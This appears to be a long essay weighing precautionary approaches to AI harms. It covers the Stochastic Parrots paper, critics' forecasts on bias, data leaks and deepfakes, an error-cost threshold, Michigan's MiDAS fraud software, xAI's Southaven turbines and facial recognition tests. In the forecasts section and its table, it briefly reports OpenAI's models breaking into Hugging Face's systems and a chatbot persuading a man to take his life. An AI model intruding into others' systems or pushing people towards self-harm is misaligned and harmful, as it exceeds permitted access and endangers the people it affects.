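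On both accounts Gebru raised the possibility of resigning, so the dispute is partly about whether a conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation. Dean's criticism of the paper's scholarship is easier to check. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but presented these efforts as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had checked his own papers only for sensitive material. Dean's criticism about energy was better supported, and he co-authored the 2021 correction, but it came out after the conference, so the paper could not have cited it.

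The published paper leaves out the names of three Google authors. According to the acknowledgments, an employer required some authors to remove their names. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with Gebru at Google and was fired in February 2021, is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Advice that depends on researchers thinking ahead is hard to follow when their employer sells the product and can stop them from publishing.

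### Does the argument need the parrot?

The phrase "stochastic parrots" is now better known than the paper's stopping rule. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, writes that she has followed its use on social media for five years, at first because she was interested in a new coinage as a linguist. The phrase expresses the claim that language models do not understand language, and critics of the paper often attack that claim as if the paper's other arguments depended on it.

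Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not depend on its claim that language models do not understand language. A model that understood every word would use the same amount of electricity, and its makers might still not know what was in its training data. The argument about wasted research does depend on the claim, because if building bigger models produces machines that understand language, the researchers who built them were not misled. Even then, the complaint that languages with little text get left behind would remain.

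Bender and colleagues' argument about generated text depends partly on the claim that nobody meant anything by it. Their other reason why fluent text misleads is that nobody answers for it. They linked the two by treating accountability for the truth as a test of whether a system really intends to communicate. But accountability and understanding don't always go together. A company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing the model, and a machine that understood everything could still flood a message board with anonymous lies.

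Progress since 2021 has strengthened the case against the claim. The evidence that models relied on accidental cues came from older models on particular tests, and such cues can't easily explain work that impresses experts. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, have praised newer models' mathematical reasoning. The systems that Bender and colleagues described in 2021 learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward them for correct answers.

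The best defence of the claim is consistent with all these achievements. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a system given only the forms cannot learn the pairing. They imagined an intelligent octopus with access only to the form of a language, and argued that it would learn only patterns in that form. Children, by contrast, learn words among other people, in shared situations. Success in mathematics is weak evidence against this view, since a program can check a formal proof from its symbols alone. Bender was still making the argument in 2026.

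If the claim that language models lack understanding means that they will fail at tasks for which people need understanding, their record since 2021 counts heavily against it. If it means only that a model has no intentions towards its readers and does not share their world, it may well be true, but it gives no reason to expect any particular failure.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. Bender and colleagues cited research showing that people judge a translation more adequate when it reads fluently, even if it is wrong.

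The claim that chatbots only stitch words together matters more to the critics' dismissal of catastrophe than to their account of present harms. Someone who believes it has a reason to call runaway AI imaginary, as DAIR did in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that reason, because OpenAI's models got into another company's systems whether or not they understood what they were doing.

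## What the critics predicted and what happened

The critics say they act on harms that have already happened, but in 2021 and 2023 they also warned of harms that nobody had yet recorded. Enough time has passed to check those forecasts, and they are a reasonable test of harm-based precaution, because a rule based on resemblance to known harms is useful only if the resemblance identifies real dangers.

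### The forecasts

Bender and colleagues made five predictions that can be checked. They warned that language models' fluency could mislead people, that extremists could use the models to create fake supporters, and that the models could leak personal data. They also expected the models to amplify biases in their training text, and later models to learn those biases by training on the synthetic text.

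Nine months later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a longer list of 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They wanted developers to find remedies for the observed risks, such as stereotypes, leaks of private data and false information. For the anticipated ones, including disinformation, personalised scams and malicious code, they asked for further analysis of how likely the harm was. This division is close to the one between prevention and precaution, with further study as the precautionary measure.

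However, their term "observed" is looser than "documented". They classed harm from bad medical advice as observed, although their example involved no real patient. In a test, doctors asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should".

In 2023 the advocacy group Accountable Tech added the warning about elections, along with AI Now and EPIC, two of the critics' main organisations. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* lists "turbocharging election manipulation and scams" among the near-term harms of AI.

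### Bias, leaks and fluent errors

The safest prediction was that language models would produce stereotypes, because tests had partly confirmed it before the end of 2021. When researchers had GPT-3 complete analogies about religious groups, it linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5 per cent, according to Weidinger and colleagues. In another test, GPT-3 wrote stories in which female characters were less powerful than male ones.

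It is harder to establish whether models amplify bias, because a researcher would have to compare a model's output with the text it learned from, and companies often keep that text secret. The lack of documentation that Bender and colleagues complained about therefore makes this forecast of theirs hard to test.

The prediction matters most where a model helps make decisions about people. Weidinger and colleagues expected that a model reading CVs might pass over groups that employers had discriminated against in the past. Amazon had already run into this problem with a hiring tool it tried to build, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers removed that penalty, but the tool still preferred men because it had learned from the company's own hiring record, and Amazon gave up on it.

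Later tests have found unequal treatment, but not always in the predicted direction. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, of the University of Washington, had language models match CVs to job descriptions and found that the models mostly favoured white-sounding names. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that leading chatbots favoured Black and female applicants when given realistic details about the employer. Either result would be discrimination, but only the first matches the critics' prediction. Both studies were experiments, so neither involved harm to an actual applicant.

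When Bender and colleagues predicted that language models could reveal personal data, some evidence already existed. At least 0.1 per cent of the text that researchers sampled from GPT-2 was copied word for word from its training data, and some of the copied text identified real people. Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Users brought a class action, and the company was fined for collecting their data without consent.

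Fluent errors have misled people who had good reason to check them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Weidinger and colleagues had warned that better models might not solve this, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time if people come to rely on it. Real cases resembling that of their fictitious patient have also been reported. In 2023 Accountable Tech cited a man whom a chatbot had "persuaded" to take his own life, and families have since sued over other suicides.

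Synthetic text has entered later training data. Developers even produce it on purpose, because models can learn from worked examples written by other models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models got steadily worse, losing the rarer kinds of text first, which is a reason to worry that minority voices will disappear. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models largely avoid this decline if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it. Neither experiment settles the more specific prediction by Bender and colleagues that stereotypes would grow from one generation of models to the next.

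The forecast about extremists is the hardest of the five to check. Synthetic supporters are meant to pass for people, so an investigator would have to identify their posts and then show that the posts had swayed a particular recruit.

### Election deepfakes

Several researchers predicted the opposite of what the critics warned about elections. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, disputed three fears about generative AI. The first was that it would flood the public with falsehoods. They replied that falsehoods are already abundant and free, and that a small group of committed partisans seeks them out and reads most of them. The second was that falsehoods would become more convincing. They estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain an overall advantage, because most people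 read far more reliable news. The third was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each voter. They answered that AI does not reduce the cost of reaching people, and that tailored political messages have had small effects.

They limited the argument mostly to rich democracies with competitive news media. They also set aside accidental errors by chatbots because they saw no clear way these could pose a significant risk to society.

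The 2024 elections were a first test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to speak to voters and told them so. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that producing the same content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

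They also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing. For example, someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. The News Literacy Project counted seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated ones in the American campaign. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI-generated ones.

The study has weaknesses, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan admit. They had publicly predicted the result, and they judged the intent behind each case themselves. The database may have many gaps, although a rival list begun in September 2023 had only 133 entries. They estimated the cost of single items, while a campaign might want ten thousand. They would reply that the difficulty is getting voters to look at ten thousand fakes, not producing them.

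Simon and Altay came back to the subject in 2025, in *Don't Panic Yet*, and concluded that the predicted effects had not happened. Their strongest evidence predates generative AI. A review of 40 field experiments on American general elections found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much ordinary advertising barely moves people, a fake video is unlikely to do much better. The evidence is weaker for AI that talks with voters. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots can change opinions, but participants in most of those studies were paid, and campaigns would have to find voters willing to chat.

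Deepfakes can do damage even when they don't change votes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes Daniel Schiff, a researcher who tracks political deepfakes, as saying that they did "seemingly quite effectively stir partisan animus" in 2024. Someone who worries more about contempt between parties than about a stolen election could therefore accept all of the sceptics' findings about votes and still consider the warning partly right.

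The American midterms of November 2026 were a harder test because campaigns had adopted AI by then. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, had found less than $50,000 worth of AI-made adverts in the whole 2024 cycle. By 11 October 2026 it had counted 220 of them, costing $137 million, and only 27 per cent carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). One attack on Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a fabricated photograph of his family. AI also saves much more money on adverts like these than on the crude fakes of 2024. The ad maker Fred Davis said that a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000.

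The final total was at least 187 million dollars, more than 90 per cent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties said the adverts had done little, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One Democratic strategist thought many of the adverts, such as one showing a Trojan horse full of left-wing politicians, were too absurd to persuade anyone. These are opinions, not measurements, and a candidate who lost might have lost by more without the adverts. The forecast that AI would flood campaigns with fabricated scenes has come true, two years late, but there is still no good evidence that these scenes have changed an election result.

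### Sexual deepfakes

Even sceptics who doubt that deepfakes sway elections accept that sexual deepfakes do serious harm. These are naked or pornographic images of a real person, usually a woman, made with AI from an ordinary photograph without her consent. Kapoor and Narayanan list them, along with child sexual abuse material, among the "real dangers" of synthetic media. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that sexual deepfakes, unlike a fake speech aimed at voters, can do harm without reaching a large audience. A fake nude can ruin a woman's life after a few of her colleagues or classmates have seen it, so their arguments about limited attention and low demand don't apply.

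Neither of the 2021 papers predicted that people would use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, although Deeptrace had found in 2019 that nearly all deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. Bender and colleagues were writing about text, and Weidinger and colleagues explicitly left out models that combine language with images. By 2023 critics at Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC had called for a ban on distributing such images. Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to undress real women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

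Loud warnings about elections may have drawn attention away from other AI harms. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought that excessive alarm about misinformation could overshadow non-consensual pornography and scams. That year, Gebru and her co-authors had raised the same objection to talk of runaway AI. If attention is as scarce as they believed, the critics' own less certain forecasts also take up some of it.

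### The record

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models repeat and amplify bias (2021) | Stereotypes in many tests; hiring tests differ on who loses | Repetition borne out; amplification undecided |
| Fluent text misleads readers (2021) | Lawyers and others relied on invented facts | Borne out |
| Models give away personal data (2021) | Researchers extracted it, and a chatbot disclosed bank details | Borne out, mostly by the end of 2021 |
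| Synthetic posts recruit extremists (2021) | Very hard to trace | Undecided |
| Biased synthetic text enters later training data (2021) | Synthetic text did; its effect on bias is unclear | Entry borne out; harm undecided |
| Models help to write malicious code (2021) | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026 | Borne out |
| AI makes scams worse (2021, 2023) | Fake videos of politicians have promoted frauds | Happens; scale undecided |
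| AI manipulates elections (2021, 2023) | No large effect in 2024; a flood of adverts in 2026 | Not borne out at the scale feared |

The entry on scams is based on little evidence. In four of the 78 cases in the WIRED database, fraudsters used fake videos of politicians to take people's money. Kapoor and Narayanan set these cases aside as a separate problem. They noted that more realistic video could make a scam more convincing, but doubted that it would do the same for propaganda.

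### Problems with keeping score

Some of the forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. The forecast of AI "turbocharging" election manipulation gives no date, size or unit of measurement. Accountable Tech could cite 187 million dollars of AI-made adverts as proof, while a sceptic could cite the losing candidates as evidence against it. The 2021 papers are more careful, but they mostly claim that something "could" happen, which a single case is enough to confirm. The table would look worse for the critics if it showed how often each harm occurs and how much of it AI has added.

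The choice of forecasts also affects the score. Of the 21 risks in the DeepMind paper, the table includes those that were easiest to check or caused the most argument. Adding more kinds of bias test would improve the critics' score, while splitting the election warning into flooding, persuasion and personalisation would count as three failures. The sceptics' score also depends on which predictions are included, and they have mostly assessed their own.

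A warning can look mistaken because it prevented the harm it described. In January 2024 a robocall using a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that the audio had taken 20 minutes and one dollar to make. The political consultant behind it faced a six-million-dollar fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers some support for the idea that fear of consequences holds people back. It found that influencers and political consultants keep their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational damage. Kapoor and Narayanan instead emphasise the difficulty of distribution. If fear of consequences did hold people back, the rules and public hostility to deepfakes helped prevent harm, and the calm of 2024 is weaker evidence that the danger was never there.

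In one case, though, a precaution lapsed and the harm did not appear. OpenAI held back its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019, partly because it feared that people would use them for misinformation. In 2023 Meta openly released LLaMA, a far more powerful family of models, and news outlets again reported fears of a flood of misinformation. By the end of 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA to persuade voters on a large scale. Holding back GPT-2 therefore probably prevented little of the harm OpenAI feared.

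Hansen and Tickner would not yet call the election warning a false alarm, because they would want scientists to be highly confident that the danger was absent, and the 2026 evidence is too thin for that. How much harm a false alarm would do depends on the remedy. Accountable Tech asked for a ban on wilfully deceiving people to stop them voting. That ban would restrict honest campaigns very little, so on Bradford Hill's reasoning slight evidence might be enough to justify it. A ban on all AI-generated campaign material would need much better evidence, since it would also have stopped the candidate with laryngitis from using AI to speak.

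### Arguing from analogy

The most accurate forecasts drew close analogies with previously measured harms. Researchers knew that models trained on biased text produced biased output and that larger models memorised more of their data, so they could reasonably expect the same of the next model. Amazon's hiring tool was a good guide to the danger of unequal treatment but not to who would suffer from it.

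The election forecast relied on a weaker analogy. Weidinger and colleagues pointed to automated accounts that, by one estimate, had posted about a fifth of all tweets on the 2016 American presidential election, but they admitted that it was hard to assess what such campaigns had achieved. Because there was good evidence of the bots but not of their effect on voters, the comparison could show that AI would produce more propaganda but not that the propaganda would work. Regulators who restrict a new chemical because it resembles a known poison have stronger grounds, since they know that the poison made people ill.

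There was better precedent for sexual deepfakes than for election deepfakes. By 2021, people had been making and sharing sexual deepfake videos of identifiable women for several years. The two papers missed the danger because they covered only text.

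## Environmental justice and the question of who pays for errors

False alarms and missed harms usually hurt different people. A false alarm hurts a product's maker and its users, while a missed harm may hurt people who never used the product. Activists in the American environmental justice movement made this difference a political issue, and Bender and colleagues drew on the activists' work in 2021.

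### From the 1991 Principles to language models

The environmental justice movement grew out of protests against waste dumps and factories in mostly Black, Latino or Native American communities. In 1982 police in Warren County, North Carolina, arrested more than 500 people who were trying to stop the state from burying contaminated soil in a poor, mostly Black community. Five years later the United Church of Christ reported that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous-waste sites better than income did, a pattern organisers called environmental racism.

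In October 1991, delegates to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington adopted 17 Principles of Environmental Justice, several of which deal with who pays for mistakes. The delegates wanted producers of toxic waste to be responsible for cleaning it up, victims to receive full compensation, and communities to take part as equal partners in every stage of a decision. They also demanded an end to the production of all toxins, hazardous wastes and radioactive materials, but did not use the word "precaution" or discuss how much evidence a restriction needs.

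People from the movement were at Wingspread seven years later, including Jackie Warledo of the Indigenous Environmental Network and Diane Takvorian of the Environmental Health Coalition, a San Diego group that campaigns against pollution in poor neighbourhoods. Their presence is a documented link between the movement and the Wingspread statement, but the statement does not mention the 1991 Principles, race or poverty. Its call for a democratic process that includes the people affected resembles the Principles' demand for equal partnership, though a company could include residents without giving them an equal say.

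The argument about errors comes from the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991). Factory inspectors who test samples from a batch of goods distinguish the producer's risk of rejecting a good batch from the consumer's risk of accepting a bad one. Shrader-Frechette applied the distinction to whole technologies. Assessors who insist on strong proof of harm protect the producer and leave the public to bear the harm from their mistakes. She argued that they should protect the public instead when the evidence is uncertain and the possible harm is grave, because the public usually gains less from the technology, knows less about it and has not agreed to the risk.

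Kristin Shrader-Frechette herself connected this argument to the environmental justice movement in *Environmental Justice* (2002), which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat people unequally. Carl Cranor, another philosopher, had written about the costs of the two kinds of error in regulating toxic chemicals, and he was also at Wingspread.

The climate argument in the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" draws openly on the environmental justice movement. Bender and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert Bullard, whose studies of landfills in Houston helped to found research on environmental racism. One of their examples is the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, while nobody builds models for Dhivehi, its language, as large as those for English.

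The link to precaution is weaker. They mention neither the 1991 Principles nor the precautionary principle in their section on environmental cost. Their advice to weigh the costs before building resembles the Wingspread statement, but they could equally have taken it from the computer scientists they cite who were already asking for energy reports. Other critics openly borrowed from environmental law when they modelled algorithmic impact assessments on environmental review.

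### From the cost of errors to an evidence threshold

Shrader-Frechette's argument can be turned into a rule with a little arithmetic. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed harm, and p the probability that a product is harmful. A regulator who restricts the product makes a mistake if it is safe, so the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × F. A regulator who allows it makes a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is p × M. Restricting is the better choice when

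p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so F is 1 and M is 9. The threshold is then 10 per cent. If the probability of harm is 20 per cent, allowing the product has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for restricting it. At 5 per cent, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the regulator should allow the product.

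Only the ratio of M to F matters, so the comparison between deaths and lost sales still has to be made, but it does not require putting a dollar value on a death. The derivation also assumes that the restriction would prevent the harm and that a correct decision causes no loss.

Suppose the company that sells the product makes the decision and counts only its own costs. It bears all of F. If it also bears a tenth of M, perhaps through lawsuits, its threshold rises from 10 to 53 per cent. If it bears none of M, it will keep selling until harm is certain.

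| Whose costs count | F | M | Evidence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A company that bears a tenth of the missed harm | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| A company that bears a hundredth of it | 1 | 0.09 | 92% |
| A company that bears none of it | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Neighbours who lose nothing from a restriction | 0 | 9 | 0% |

This result doesn't require dishonesty, because a company's managers could believe every study of their product and still demand near-certainty. The bottom row shows the opposite distortion, in which neighbours who gain nothing from a factory would close it on any suspicion. A decision-maker who counts everyone's losses avoids both distortions, but would still treat a loss to a poor family the same as an equal loss to a rich company. Counting injuries to already burdened people double would raise M to 18 and lower the threshold to about 5 per cent.

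A disaster that killed everyone would make M so large that the threshold would fall almost to zero, so people who fear one can ask for precaution on little evidence. Gebru objects to what this reasoning leaves out. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

### Inductive risk

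The formula requires someone to judge how bad each error is before anyone can say whether the evidence is strong enough. Richard Rudner made the same point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. Rudner, like Bradford Hill after him, held that how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

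Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report, for example, a 97 per cent probability that a drug is safe and leave the decision to doctors and officials. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 97 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 97 per cent, again on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide which marks on slides of liver tissue were tumours, and experts classified the same slides differently. An expert who calls borderline slides harmless will raise fewer false alarms and miss more harms. This choice affects the probability before any official sees it.

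Douglas also argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. Neither a resident's fear of a power plant nor a company's need for electricity changes how poisonous the exhaust is.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from examples, so few people would call it AI today. The program compared claimants' statements with employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and lost the job in February could appear to have been paid while on benefits. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud.

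For almost two years the agency let the program issue many of these findings without staff review. The accused had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, though that figure does not measure the error rate across all benefit decisions.

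The error-cost formula can be applied to each accusation, with F as the harm of accusing an honest person and M as the harm of letting a fraud pass. Only about 7 per cent of the accusations were correct, so accusing everyone in that group made sense only if a missed fraud was more than 13 times as bad as a false accusation. Judging by the penalties, a false accusation is the worse error. If a claimant wrongly receives 1,000 dollars, the state loses 1,000 dollars, but if the state wrongly accuses someone of taking that amount, the person can lose 5,000. By those figures, an accusation is justified only if it is at least 83 per cent likely to be correct. The threshold rises to 91 per cent under the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

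The agency could use a threshold close to zero because it bore almost none of the harm from a false accusation, and the penalties went into one of its own funds. A company that demands certainty before it withdraws a product likewise sets its threshold without counting the harm to other people.

The accused sued in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the state then settled for $20 million, nine years after the first accusations. It had separately refunded about the same amount. Divided among the roughly 21,000 people the review cleared, the settlement would come to less than $1,000 each. Taxpayers paid for it, presumably including many of the accused.

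A cheap trial would probably have prevented most of this. Staff could have run the program on a few hundred old claims and checked each result by hand before using it to accuse anybody. Such a trial needs very little evidence to justify it because its F is so small. Other governments could also have learned from Michigan's experience. Australia began a similar scheme in 2016, after Michigan had stopped the automated findings. Officials spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, and the government eventually gave up more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts.

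### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

Bender and colleagues were mostly concerned with carbon dioxide, which does its damage far from where it is emitted. The gas turbines that power xAI's data centres also pollute the air that people nearby breathe. They emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, along with fine particles and formaldehyde.

xAI's first large data centre, Colossus, is in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, near the Boxtown neighbourhood. In July 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), whose lawyers represent the objectors, put the cancer risk in mostly Black South Memphis at four times the national average and pointed out that the area already failed the national smog standard. xAI had been running more than 30 temporary turbines there without permits, under a 364-day exemption. That month the county health department gave the company a permit for 15 permanent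 ones.

The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. They argued that the temporary turbines had been illegal and that the county should therefore delay the permit. On 15 December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender. By then xAI had removed the temporary turbines, and the board considered the matter moot. The company's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was unclear.

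A month later, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its rule on gas turbines and wrote that it had historically regulated even portable ones as stationary sources, as the NAACP (2026) pointed out. The objectors took this to mean that the turbines had needed permits all along.

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that the number of turbines had grown from 18 to 57 by June 2026, and by November it was 69.

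The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. Its complaint covers 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, also lists potential emissions of up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, and says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The emissions figures are the plaintiffs' estimates, not measurements.

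The court has rejected two attempts to end the case. On 19 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the US Justice Department could join the lawsuit but not end it. Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP, arguing that only the executive branch may enforce federal law (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines did not qualify as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's contrary opinion did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

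Brown has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or whether it must stop the turbines while the case continues. Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked her on 30 November to let it appeal.

Meanwhile the turbines keep running. The state regulator says the ruling does not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The regulator has sought the maximum penalty, $25,000 a day, because the company began building at Southaven without water permits, so it does act against xAI when it thinks the law is clear. In November the state permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines, according to Ireland's (2026) *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. The company says it will remove the temporary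 ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. Temporary turbines will then have run at the site for about two years.

The residents' case is mostly one for prevention. Medical researchers established long ago that these pollutants aggravate asthma and heart disease, but it is unclear how much of them reaches the neighbours. At the Memphis hearing, xAI cited data showing no high pollution near its data centre, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI's turbine use* (2025). At Southaven, researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that emissions of nitrogen oxides had averaged about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates, according to Myers, in *Study*. The two findings concern different sites, and neither shows how many people became ill. They also depend on the kind of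 choices Douglas described, including where and when to measure and what to call "high".

The Clean Air Act already puts a precautionary burden of proof on companies by requiring a permit before they build a major source of pollution. Mississippi's exemption removed that burden from xAI and left the neighbours to prove their case in court. The NAACP is asking for the burden to be put back on xAI.

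If the NAACP wins, xAI could face penalties of up to 124,426 dollars a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost about 45 million dollars, a small amount compared with the more than 20 billion the company has invested in the area. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about 1.2 billion. Penalties on that scale would make the company account for some of M, but the money would go to the US Treasury, not to the people who breathed the exhaust.

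xAI and its supporters reply that F is enormous. The company told the court that stopping the turbines would make its operations "precipitously shut down", as IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* reports. A Defense Department official called the continued operation of Grok a matter of "paramount national security", and said that it had helped American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If this is right, a mistaken halt would hurt more people than xAI's shareholders, and the evidence threshold for one should be higher.

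However, F depends on the remedy. A sudden halt would be very costly, while an order to fit pollution controls within a few months would cost much less. WREG reported that xAI promised "state-of-the-art emissions control technology" when it received its Memphis permit, so the company evidently considers such controls practical.

### What restriction costs poor communities

Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The political scientist Christopher Foreman argued in *The Promise and Peril of Environmental Justice* (1998) that campaigns against particular industrial plants could deprive poor communities of jobs and draw attention away from worse dangers to their health, such as smoking. DAIR later argued similarly that talk of runaway AI draws attention away from present harms.

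The same objection applies to AI. An agency that stops looking for fraud may have less money for honest claimants. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that a shutdown at Southaven would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". Poorer residents would probably be the first to feel job losses or cuts in public services.

Supporters of environmental justice can accept all this without giving up the rule, because lost jobs belong in F. Tripling F in the earlier example would raise the threshold from 10 to 25 per cent, which is still far below proof. But they have to estimate F from evidence about who would lose. In Southaven, some residents have filed a class action over the turbines' constant noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. General figures about the state's economy are a poor measure of what these residents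 would lose if the turbines stopped.

Some critics are too quick to dismiss the benefits of AI. In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, a paper on the harms of the AI industry, Bird (2026) calls the promised benefits of language models "imaginary" and says that it is pointless to wait for them. On that view, a mistaken restriction would lose almost nothing, so almost any suspicion would justify one. But even Bender and colleagues counted better captions for deaf people as a real benefit.

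The 1991 delegates also answered the threat of lost jobs by insisting that workers should not have to choose between an unsafe livelihood and unemployment. In practice, this means looking for a third option, such as cleaner turbines, before comparing F with M. They also wanted the people who would bear both kinds of error to help make the decision. Participation does not guarantee a fair result, because residents can disagree and the best-organised group may not speak for the rest. The Memphis Flyer reported that the board in Memphis heard six speakers from each side and that people from Boxtown complained about the lack of public input. The Southaven exemption gave residents even less say, because a company that needs no permit does not have to wait for public comments on one.

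## Bans and moratoria on facial recognition

By April 2026, more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions had banned their police from using facial recognition, according to Yu and Wessler's article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Three large companies stopped selling the technology to police in 2020.

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, which it uses to score how closely the face resembles others. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. Police usually compare one face with a database, such as a collection of mugshots, to identify a stranger.

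### What the tests measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that critics cite most often, tested whether commercial software could tell women from men, which is neither of these tasks. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist gave each person's skin its final rating on a six-point scale. They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

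| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

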